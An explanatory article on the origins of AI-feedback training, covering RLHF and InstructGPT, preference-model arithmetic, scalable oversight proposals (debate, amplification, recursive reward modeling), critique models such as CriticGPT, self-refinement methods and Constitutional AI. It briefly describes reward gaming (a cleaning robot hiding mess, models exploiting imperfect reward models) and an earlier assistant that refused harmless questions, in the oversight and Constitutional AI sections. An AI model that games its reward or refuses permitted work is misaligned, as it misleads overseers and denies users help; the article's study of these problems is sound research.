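# Where AI-feedback training came from: alignment research, chatbot evaluation and synthetic data

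## What AI feedback is and how its origins can be traced

AI feedback is any label, score, comparison or critique that a model produces about a language model's output, whether its own or another model's. Developers use it in training to decide which kinds of answer a model should learn to give, and in testing to grade the results. When they first trained chat assistants in the early 2020s, they paid people for these judgments, but models now supply a large share of them.

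Two groups of researchers had reasons to want that change. Some, chiefly at the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, wanted ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. Others, many of them at universities, wanted cheaper benchmarks for chatbots or cheaper training data. Here, "oversight research" means work whose stated aims include solving that supervision problem or alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). "Evaluation and data work" means work whose stated aim is cheaper benchmarking or cheaper data. The two can produce methods that look identical, so tracing a method's origin takes some care.

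### How people trained InstructGPT

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict what text comes next. Predicting text well does not by itself make the model a good assistant. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it produced a mystical dialogue about the flavor of smelly feet. Post-training is the later training that makes the model a useful and safe assistant.

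The standard example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built out of GPT-3 at OpenAI. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. Demonstrations. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Comparisons. The model produced several answers to the same prompt and a contractor ranked them, between four and nine at a time. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons; a ranking of nine contains 36. From rankings on some 33,000 prompts, a separate model learned to predict which of two answers a contractor would choose. This is the preference model, also called a reward model.
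3. Reinforcement learning. The assistant answered 31,000 further prompts for which nobody had written or ranked anything. The preference model scored each answer, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the assistant close to its step-one version, because a model that trains too hard against an imperfect score learns to exploit the imperfections.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, combines human comparisons with reinforcement learning. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took under 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. InstructGPT still got the sock question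 wrong, offering several theories about why people eat socks after meditating.

RLHF is older than chat assistants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, used it to train programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People watched pairs of video clips of a program's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one they liked better. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior that is hard to write a reward for by hand. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to grade, so they judged less than 1% of the program's interactions and a reward model trained on their choices scored the rest.

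### From comparisons to a score

The preference model gives every answer a single number, r. The numbers mean something only by comparison, through this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Say answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a contractor would pick A 73 times in 100. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 0 gives 50%. Adding ten points to both answers changes nothing. (By coincidence 73% is also about how often InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another, so even a very good preference model should not be much surer than this on a typical pair.)

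Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. For each pair, it reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the contractor picked A and 1.31 if the contractor picked B. Training adjusts the scores more in the second case because the model's prediction was wrong.

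This arithmetic works the same way whether a person or a model made the choice. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, is RLHF with a model's comparisons in place of some or all of the human ones. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes it as replacing the probability that a person prefers A with the probability that an AI labeler does. The later steps stay the same, including their weaknesses, and any bias in the labeler passes into the reward.

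RLAIF differs from InstructGPT in where the reward model's training data comes from. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on contractors' judgments, while in RLAIF another model supplies the judgments, based on its own training or on instructions a developer writes for it. InstructGPT could still be said to use machine feedback, since a model scored every answer in step three. Wolfe's explanatory article *RLAIF* makes roughly this point when it calls the training of a reward model a form of automation.

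### Four jobs a model can take over

Judging is only one of the jobs a model can do in this process. It can also think up the tasks, write the answers and, in some cases, criticize those answers before they are judged. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of this work models can take over. It compared the human and machine-made preference data that a fixed budget buys. For the machine-made data, a small model read a randomly drawn description of a person, invented a request from that user and wrote two replies. A larger model compared the replies 32 times, in shuffled order, and the one it chose most often was treated as the preferred reply.

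| Job | InstructGPT, 2022 | Machine-made data, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | OpenAI's customers and contractors | An 8-billion-parameter model |
| Writing model answers to imitate | Contractors | The same model; winning replies serve as the examples |
| Criticizing answers | Nobody | Nobody |
| Judging answers | Contractors | A 32-billion-parameter model |

The row for criticism is empty on both sides, which shows that a pipeline can replace people in every other job without using critiques. A model can also write critiques for a human judge without replacing anyone, and a developer can have a model write tasks and answers but never collect a comparison. These are separate inventions, so a claim about who came up with "AI feedback" is hard to assess unless we know which one it concerns.

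People still confuse Constitutional AI with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), partly because of a paper's title. Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF in *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* (2022), which describes a method in which a model critiques, revises and compares answers according to written principles. Nathan Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that having both ideas in the title confused readers from the start about how they relate. He describes Constitutional AI as the example that set off the wider field of RLAIF. Wolfe discusses Anthropic's paper at length but credits a 2023 Google paper with proposing RLAIF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also attaches the name to the Google paper. Both texts date RLAIF about a year late and attribute it to the wrong company.

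### Supervising what people cannot check

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate, and the term also refers to research on that problem. The Anthropic paper *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known definition, describing it as the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

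No AI system in 2022 broadly outperformed the people supervising it, so researchers simulated that situation with an arrangement called sandwiching. The model knows more than its supervisors but less than experts, who check the outcome at the end. In a simplified version that used answer keys instead of experts, non-specialists answered hard exam and reading questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, with results from four people on each task, but it illustrates the research goal of helping people make correct judgments they could not have reached alone.

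Making labeling cheaper is a different goal from oversight. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents. On their helpfulness task, a few hundred dollars of synthetic data produced most of the improvement that synthetic data could give, but $13,000 of human data produced a larger improvement for two of the three models they trained. People could do this task well, but their labels were expensive. The AI judge was also about four times the size of the models it helped to train. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the difficulties of oversight research, describes the field's goal as protocols by which a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one.

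A rough test is to imagine that human labels were free. The case for synthetic comparisons would mostly disappear, while the problem that Bowman and colleagues pose would remain. The test does not settle every case, though. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, illustrates oversight with an AI that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. A second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, so a lawyer needs to read only those. Lawyers could presumably check the whole contract if they were paid for enough hours, so the example is partly about cost too. The same document treats cheap AI judges as a separate topic. These judges extend oversight to far more cases than people could be paid to review, but they are less accurate and should identify which cases to refer upward.

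The two ideas were linked from the beginning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which presented scalable oversight as a research problem, gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its owner wants a result that would still please them after hours of inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training run, so the robot learns from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and may learn to hide the mess. Limited oversight can therefore cause a safety problem. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, lists two practical difficulties that motivate scalable oversight: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some behavior is too complex for people to evaluate.

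So far, industry has visibly adopted only the cheaper forms of AI feedback. Lambert calls RLAIF a default method in post-training, although he adds that leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using the more elaborate oversight protocols in production.

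### Five kinds of evidence, and how each can mislead

Publication dates are the easiest evidence to check. A method cannot descend from a paper that came later, unless its developers saw the work early. But a paper's date doesn't show when the idea arose or was first used. Ouyang and colleagues published the InstructGPT paper in March 2022, and their training prompts came largely from customers who were already using earlier InstructGPT models trained only on demonstrations. Companies can use a method well before they publish it, and outsiders seldom know how long before.

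The definitions of oversight research and of evaluation and data work depend on the aim that authors state. Authors usually state one, but their aims are mixed, and they choose which to emphasize. Christiano and colleagues cite worries about misaligned AI and promise a method "economical with user feedback" in the same introduction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that one of its proposals would probably help reinforcement learning regardless of safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) includes the argument that scalable oversight is ordinary capabilities research for a later stage of AI, but in a list of intuitive arguments, for and against such work, that it labels dubious. A stated aim is decent evidence of why the authors say they did the work, weaker evidence of why their employer paid for it, and almost no evidence of why anyone else copied it.

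Citations show which earlier work authors acknowledge drawing on. Christiano and colleagues, for example, write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two earlier papers, from 2012 and 2014. A missing citation does not prove independence, because ideas also spread through conversations, products and blog posts. The discussion of learning from occasional rewards in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* drew heavily on an informal essay by one of its authors, and we know this only from a footnote. Authors also cite work they found after finishing their own, so a citation does not prove influence.

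People carry methods from one place to another. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper. John Schulman, another InstructGPT author, had earlier led the work on the general-purpose algorithm that the project used for reinforcement learning. Amanda Askell worked on the InstructGPT paper at OpenAI but was at Anthropic by the time it was published, according to a footnote in the paper, and she also co-wrote the sandwiching study. Her move is a plausible route for know-how between the companies. But shared authorship can't show which part of a person's knowledge mattered.

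Shared technical parts can be misleading evidence that one project influenced another, because both may have taken the part from the same earlier source. The preference formula appears in the 2017 paper, in InstructGPT and, in altered form, in the training method that Banerjee and colleagues used in 2026. Christiano and colleagues trace the formula to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and they compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points likewise predicts who will win. A match is stronger evidence when the part is distinctive, such as a particular dataset or the wording of a prompt, because two projects are unlikely to arrive at it independently. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, modeled their synthetic conversations on a dataset that Anthropic had released.

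Most of the evidence traces InstructGPT to alignment research. OpenAI's alignment team ran the project, two of the paper's authors had helped create RLHF, and the paper presents the method as a building block for supervising AI systems more capable than people. But it also cites earlier work that used human feedback to improve translation and dialogue, so similar ideas were also developing outside oversight research.

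Where a method came from is a separate question from how much its inventors changed. Counterfactual credit is the difference a piece of research made to what developers adopted and when, compared with what would have happened without it. A method can come directly from oversight research, yet that research may deserve little counterfactual credit if others would soon have built the same thing to save money.

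## OpenAI's critique models: self-critique from oversight theory

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, contractors ranked answers, but the training did not use written explanations of what was wrong with them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, published three months after the InstructGPT paper, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to write such explanations, called critiques. People then used the critiques to judge answers more carefully.

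The stated aim was scalable oversight. Saunders and colleagues trace the idea of using AI to help human evaluators to three proposals from 2018, called iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. All three assume that people can check the help more easily than they can check the task. For example, confirming a bug that somebody has pointed out in a long program is much easier than finding it.

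### The three proposals of 2018

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed iterated amplification. A person breaks a question that is too hard to answer alone into smaller questions, gives those to copies of a model and combines the replies. The model then learns to imitate the combined answers, which should be a little better than what one copy could produce. The person can then use copies of the improved model on harder questions. The team tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, but the experiment could not show whether people can split up messier questions.

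*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate between two AI systems with a human judge. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. If the question is where to go on vacation, one system might answer Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports but can follow the exchange. The approach depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

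The argument for debate draws on complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem needs. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them all, so Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after about 30 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. More generally, a judge limited to quick calculations can check one system's proposed solution to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a modest amount of memory, however long they take. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger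 than NP.

However, an honest Alice still has to count the primes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original theory let the honest debater run an exponential number of steps, and they designed rules under which a polynomial number is enough. The 2018 paper's experiment tested debate on a much simpler problem, in which two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that acted as the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

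The third proposal, recursive reward modeling, came from DeepMind. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from a reward model trained on a user's feedback. For cases where the user can't judge the results, it proposes training simpler assistants first and using them to help judge the next system. For example, a user training an AI to write fantasy novels would otherwise have to read every novel, so the user first trains assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop.

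Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating a result is easier than producing it, but they acknowledge exceptions. Judging a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as answering the question, although an explanation may help. They also leave open whether the assistants' mistakes build up from one stage to the next. They suggest having one agent list the aspects of a task that need checking and another criticize the list for omissions, which comes close to what OpenAI later built.

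Leike later moved to OpenAI and is listed last on the critique paper. Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu, listed first and second on the InstructGPT paper, also worked on it, and Saunders and colleagues thank Christiano for discussions. Together with the paper's stated aims and citations, these connections are strong evidence that it came from oversight theory.

### One model, six tasks

Saunders and colleagues mostly studied topic-based summarization, in which a model summarizes one aspect of a text. Their labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about roughly 2,000 passages. One passage is about Steve from the video game Minecraft, described as a quiet king who does all the work himself. The question is where the story is set, and the sample answer is a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention a video game.

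The team trained each model on six tasks at once:

| Task | What the model receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | A question | An answer |
| Critiqueability | A question and an answer | Yes or no: does the answer have flaws? |
| Critique | A question and an answer | A description of a flaw |
| Helpfulness | A question, an answer and a critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? |
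| Conditional refinement | A question, an answer and a critique | A new answer that deals with the critique |
| Direct refinement | A question and an answer | A better answer, with no critique to go on |

For summarization, people supplied the examples for all six tasks, and the models learned to imitate them, without reinforcement learning. In successive rounds, labelers wrote summaries, then criticized and rewrote model-written summaries, then judged model-written critiques. The models produced AI feedback, but they learned how from human-written critiques. The researchers trained each model on all six tasks so that, when criticizing, it could also use what it had learned about a passage from answering.

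In the main experiment, labelers wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The assisted labelers found about 50% more flaws. On model-written summaries, unassisted labelers found something wrong 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while assisted labelers found something wrong 78% of the time and gave an average rating of 4.9.

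Labelers who see eight critiques might simply agree with some of them, and they left most of the critiques they used unedited. To check for this, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw, and then look for that flaw in other labelers' criticisms. Labelers caught it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The summary writers also judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. The help therefore did not lead to a much higher share of bad criticisms, though many of the additional flaws were minor, such as details that a summary had left out.

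This was a proof of concept. A person could do the whole task in about ten minutes, so it wasn't really an example of work that people cannot evaluate. Human critiques were still clearly more helpful than the model's.

### Revising answers, and flaws the models did not describe

Without a person's help, the large models could often use their own critiques to write better summaries, while the small ones improved little or not at all. Refinement worked better when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful.

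However, it isn't clear that the critiques were worth the compute, because the simpler method of writing eight fresh answers and keeping the best one did about as well and used about as much compute. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best may have done better than either method.

Saunders and colleagues also measured whether the models could detect flaws that their critiques did not describe. They compared two ways of choosing between a pair of answers from a model. One used the model's critiqueability scores. In the other, the model critiqued each answer and a person judged how serious the flaws were. If choosing by score gives better answers than choosing by critique, the model has some information about quality that its critiques leave out.

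On summarization, the score picked better answers than the critiques did, and this gap showed no clear trend as models grew. The gap matters for oversight because a human judge sees only what the critique says. It also appeared on a logic puzzle, but on addition and reading-comprehension questions the critiques did better than the score. One possible explanation for the summarization gap, given in the paper, is that a model might recognize the style of a labeler whose summaries tend to be poor and mark the answer down without having found a specific flaw.

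### From summaries to code

Five months later, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic cited the critique paper as one of the few experiments on scalable oversight. In their own sandwiching study, people working with an AI assistant did better than the people or the assistant alone, but they used ordinary conversation instead of trained critiques. The researchers left out one participant on each task who had beaten the model without help, which makes the benefit look somewhat more reliable than it was. Participants also became overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

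OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a critique model based on GPT-4 that reviews computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, who worked in the company's scalable oversight team, write that their core idea follows Saunders and colleagues. They added reinforcement learning and used real programming requests from ChatGPT's training data.

It is hard to reward a good critique if nobody knows what is wrong with the code. The team therefore had contractors plant bugs:

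1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug and described it.
2. The contractor checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compared several AI critiques of the altered code with their own description of the bug.
4. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to score well on it.

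Finally, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose among them by score and length. Length matters because longer critiques catch more real bugs but also include more imaginary ones.

CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than contractors did when they reviewed the code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made on its own. The 63% figure is a better guide to ordinary use, because most of CriticGPT's training involved planted bugs. A rough extrapolation suggests that a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many bugs.

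Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. These pairs caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, but reported fewer bugs that did not exist.

The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The comparison is somewhat biased in the critic's favor, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. It still suggests that OpenAI's human labelers were missing a fair number of errors.

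McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training, but they did not test this directly by training an assistant with the improved labels. They acknowledged that a critic may remove some human biases but introduce its own, and that reinforcement learning tends to exploit consistent errors.

### Self-revision from outside oversight research

McAleese and colleagues distinguish scalable oversight, where a critique helps a human judge an answer, from self-correction, where a model uses the critique to improve its own answer. They classify Constitutional AI, which includes a critique step, as self-correction. University researchers were also working on self-correction, for reasons that had little to do with supervising advanced AI.

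Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, wanted models to meet requirements that they often miss, such as using certain words or avoiding toxic language. They trained a second model, the corrector, to repair the original model's output without changing the original model. They sampled many outputs for each prompt, scored them automatically and paired worse outputs with similar but better ones, then trained the corrector to turn the worse output into the better one. On school math problems, the corrector raised a small model's accuracy from 8.6% to 21.3%. The main version used no written critiques, though adding written feedback improved results further.

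*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler method, in which one model answered, commented on its answer and rewrote it, up to four times, without further training. The aim was to reduce the cost of human creative work. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. GPT-4 gained most in dialogue, where its refined replies won 74.6% of comparisons and its original replies won 25.4%. GPT-4 also judged some of the comparisons, and it agreed with people on about 71% of the dialogue ones.

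Self-Refine barely improved results on math because the models could not find their own mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures on code and math and attributed nearly all of them to poor feedback and only 6% to the rewriting step. A weaker model, Vicuna-13B, struggled to follow the procedure, which fits OpenAI's earlier finding that small models could not refine their answers.

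Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) introduced *Reflexion*, a method that lets an agent (a model that acts over several steps) learn from failed attempts. The agent tried a task and received a signal of success or failure. After a failure, it wrote a note about what went wrong, kept up to three such notes in memory and tried again. The aim was to get some of the benefit of reinforcement learning without retraining the model. An agent using this method completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game. On a standard set of programming problems, the method reached 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4. Reflexion often used feedback from outside the model, such as test results, so it did not depend wholly on the model's judgment of its own work.

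The citations show that these researchers knew of OpenAI's work but drew little on it. Welleck and colleagues cite the critique paper in a list of research on editing text, then note that their own method needs no human-written critiques. Madaan and colleagues cite it, along with Constitutional AI and Welleck's corrector, and classify it as a method that needs a trained refiner. They also call Self-Refine the only method in which a model uses its own feedback to improve its output, but Saunders and colleagues had reported this nine months earlier. Self-Refine added a way to do it with prompts alone. Shinn and colleagues compare their method with Self-Refine and with several systems for fixing code.

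So at least two of these groups knew of the oversight work, but there is little reason to think they needed it. Madaan and colleagues motivate their method by the way people revise drafts, citing studies of human writing from the 1980s. Anyone with a good enough model could have tried that idea without knowing about the oversight work.

### Which version today's models use

The public evidence is stronger for critiques that a model uses on its own. *Self-Refine* now counts as a standard technique, and *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among ways to improve answers by using more computation when the model responds. Researchers also still build on Reflexion. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes a plan after each failure and remembers up to three plans, and it cites savings over reinforcement learning as the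 method's advantage. These are research uses, but at least one developer, Moonshot AI, has used self-critique in training. Its Kimi K2 model learned partly from rewards based on its own judgments of its answers.

Critiques for human judges have had less visible success. CriticGPT came close to production, since it used ChatGPT's training data and contractors, but the published results show only better reviews. The more elaborate protocols have not got that far, though researchers are still working on the theory. Irving co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how debate could support an argument that an AI system is safe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, cites all three proposals from 2018.

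Cost probably accounts for much of the difference. A model can criticize its own answer with only more computing, but a critique written for a human judge also takes that person's time, and a careful code review took CriticGPT's contractors most of an hour.

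## Anthropic's Constitutional AI, 2022

OpenAI's critique models left the final judgment to a person. Six months later, Anthropic published a method that had a model make that judgment too, at least about which of two answers was less harmful. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) first had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers. They then had a model compare pairs of answers and used its choices as the signal for reinforcement learning. People supplied a short list of principles, the "constitution", but did not label which answers were harmful.

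The method was partly a response to a fault in Anthropic's earlier assistant, which the company had trained with RLHF to be both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) compared the assistant's answers and tended to reward it for dodging hostile questions, and it learned to dodge many harmless ones as well. On a test question about the best career path for a woman, it apologized and gave no answer. After one objectionable request, it could get stuck refusing for the rest of the conversation.

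### Can a model recognize harm?

Training on a model's judgments makes sense only if the model can tell a better answer from a worse one. Anthropic already had a small test of this. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues defined an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote about 200 comparisons to measure this, roughly 50 for each quality and 50 for other behavior. Each comparison had a question and two replies, one of which they considered better.

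To find out which reply a model favored, they calculated this score for each:

score = log [ P(reply given the question) / P(reply) ]

The top number is the probability that the model would write the reply given the question, and the bottom number is the probability that it would write the same reply without the question. A stock phrase that could follow almost anything scores near zero because the question hardly changes the phrase's probability.

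Models scored higher when they first read a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant. With this prompt, larger models did better even on harmlessness, although none of the conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. The models seemed to have learned more about good behavior than they had been explicitly taught. The test was rough, though. The models scored best on honesty, which the researchers found ironic because the same models made things up in conversation.

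By late 2022, Anthropic's models could pick the better reply in well over 90% of the original comparisons. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms, including some in which the evasive reply was the worse one. They used the combined set of 438 to compare a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels with a language model that answered each comparison as a multiple-choice question.

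Larger language models did much better when they reasoned in writing before choosing, and averaging over five attempts helped a little more. The trend across model sizes suggested that language models somewhat larger than 52 billion parameters, the largest size in the study, would match the preference models. Anthropic's researchers wrote the questions and decided which replies were right, so the test measured agreement with them rather than with the public.

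Anthropic was early in using a model as a judge. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert dates reliable judging by language models to the generation of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Anthropic's task was probably easier than most, since the model only had to pick the less harmful of two replies to a hostile prompt.

### Stage one: critique, revision and fine-tuning

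The first stage starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained to be helpful and nothing else, so it would go along with almost any request. It works as follows:

1. The assistant answers a prompt that is meant to provoke a harmful reply.
2. A program draws one of 16 principles at random and asks the assistant to criticize its answer accordingly. One principle asks whether the answer is suitable for young children. Another asks whether a sensitive friend or therapist might say it.
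3. The assistant rewrites the answer to deal with the critique.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with newly drawn principles, until there are four revisions.
5. A fresh language model, which has learned only to predict text, trains on the prompts and all their revisions. It doesn't see the critiques. It also trains on ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

One published example starts with a question about how to steal from a grocery store. The assistant first recommended taking small items at a busy time of day. After one critique, it wrote that stealing is wrong and mentioned food banks. The second critique described this revision as perfect, but the third called for stronger terms, and the next revision ended with a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique was that all this talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, presumably because the program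 had drawn the principle about children. The example is fairly typical, since the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later ones changed little.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary by asking models to revise their answers without writing a critique first. They scored the results with a preference model trained on human judgments of harm. Small models wrote better revisions after a critique, but critiques made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were usually less harmful than the original answers. The researchers kept the critiques because these might make the model's reasoning easier to follow and help with subtler harms.

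This result calls for some caution because a preference model did the scoring, and its scores become less reliable at the high end. But it fits OpenAI's earlier result with summaries, where critiques also added little. It also matters for tracing the method's origins, because large models apparently didn't need the critique step, which is the clearest resemblance between Constitutional AI and OpenAI's earlier research.

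### Stage two: AI comparisons as reward

The second stage follows RLHF, except that a model compares the answers instead of a person. The model from stage one writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model is given the conversation, a principle and the two answers, marked A and B, and predicts which letter should come next. This stage has its own 16 principles. One is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Another is to choose the answer that sounds more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi.

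The feedback model gives each letter a probability, which researchers usually record as a logarithm. Suppose the log-probability is −1.2 for A and −2.3 for B:

- Probability of A: e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30
- Probability of B: e^(−2.3) ≈ 0.10
- Label for A: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75

The remaining 0.60 of the probability belongs to other text the model might have written, and the division removes it. The result, 0.75, is a soft label, which shows how strongly the feedback model favors A over B. A hard label would be 1 for A and 0 for B.

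The preference model then learns from this label. If p is the probability it gives to A being the better answer, its loss is:

loss = −0.75 ln(p) − 0.25 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p is 0.75. Under the sigmoid formula for preference models, p is 0.75 when A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's, the same as the gap between −1.2 and −2.3. The preference model therefore learns roughly how confident the feedback model was. With a hard label, a wider gap would always reduce the loss, even if the choice had been close.

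Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels. They suspected this was because the feedback model's confidence was fairly well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer a 75% chance of being better, it was right about 75% of the time. Kadavath had led earlier work at Anthropic which found that language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

In a variant of the method, the feedback model first wrote out its reasoning about which answer was less harmful, a technique called chain-of-thought. The reasoning usually ended clearly in favor of one answer, so the model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and no longer a good guide to how often it was right. The researchers clamped the probabilities, which were used as training labels, to between 0.40 and 0.60. A label of 0.98 became 0.60, which lowered the target gap between the two answers' scores from about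 3.9 to 0.4. Without the clamp, the final assistant learned to give more extreme responses. A looser clamp, between 0.20 and 0.80, helped only slightly.

Using a different principle for each comparison made the preference model more robust than using the same one throughout. The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary RLHF.

### How many human labels remained

The preference model was trained on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by the feedback model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people, so people still supplied about 43% of the comparisons. The assistant that wrote the critiques and revisions had also learned to be helpful from human comparisons. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts while trying to bait earlier models, and a model wrote the other 140,335.

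Anthropic's researchers removed human labels about harm but kept those about helpfulness, so their result is narrower than "training without human feedback". They expected that they could remove the helpfulness labels too, but left that for later.

### Less harmful and less evasive

Crowdworkers tested the assistants by chatting with two at a time and choosing the better reply at each turn. After stage one, the constitutional assistant was more harmful than the one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After stage two, it was clearly less harmful, without a large loss of helpfulness. The version with chain-of-thought was slightly less harmful still and perhaps slightly less helpful.

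The new assistant was also almost never evasive. On the question about careers for women, it recommended any field that a woman is passionate about and that uses her skills, and advised looking for employers who offer flexibility and advancement.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older method, however. The researchers told crowdworkers in these tests to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The human labels used to train the rival assistant came from an earlier period, when crowdworkers had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. New human labels might have closed part of the gap, but the researchers did not collect any. On a separate measure, which used a model to predict how harmful people would rate each answer, both assistants became steadily less harmful during training.

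With too much training, the constitutional assistant could become harsh with users, or add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, which seemed to help. With RLHF, the same correction might have required writing new instructions for crowdworkers and paying them for new comparisons.

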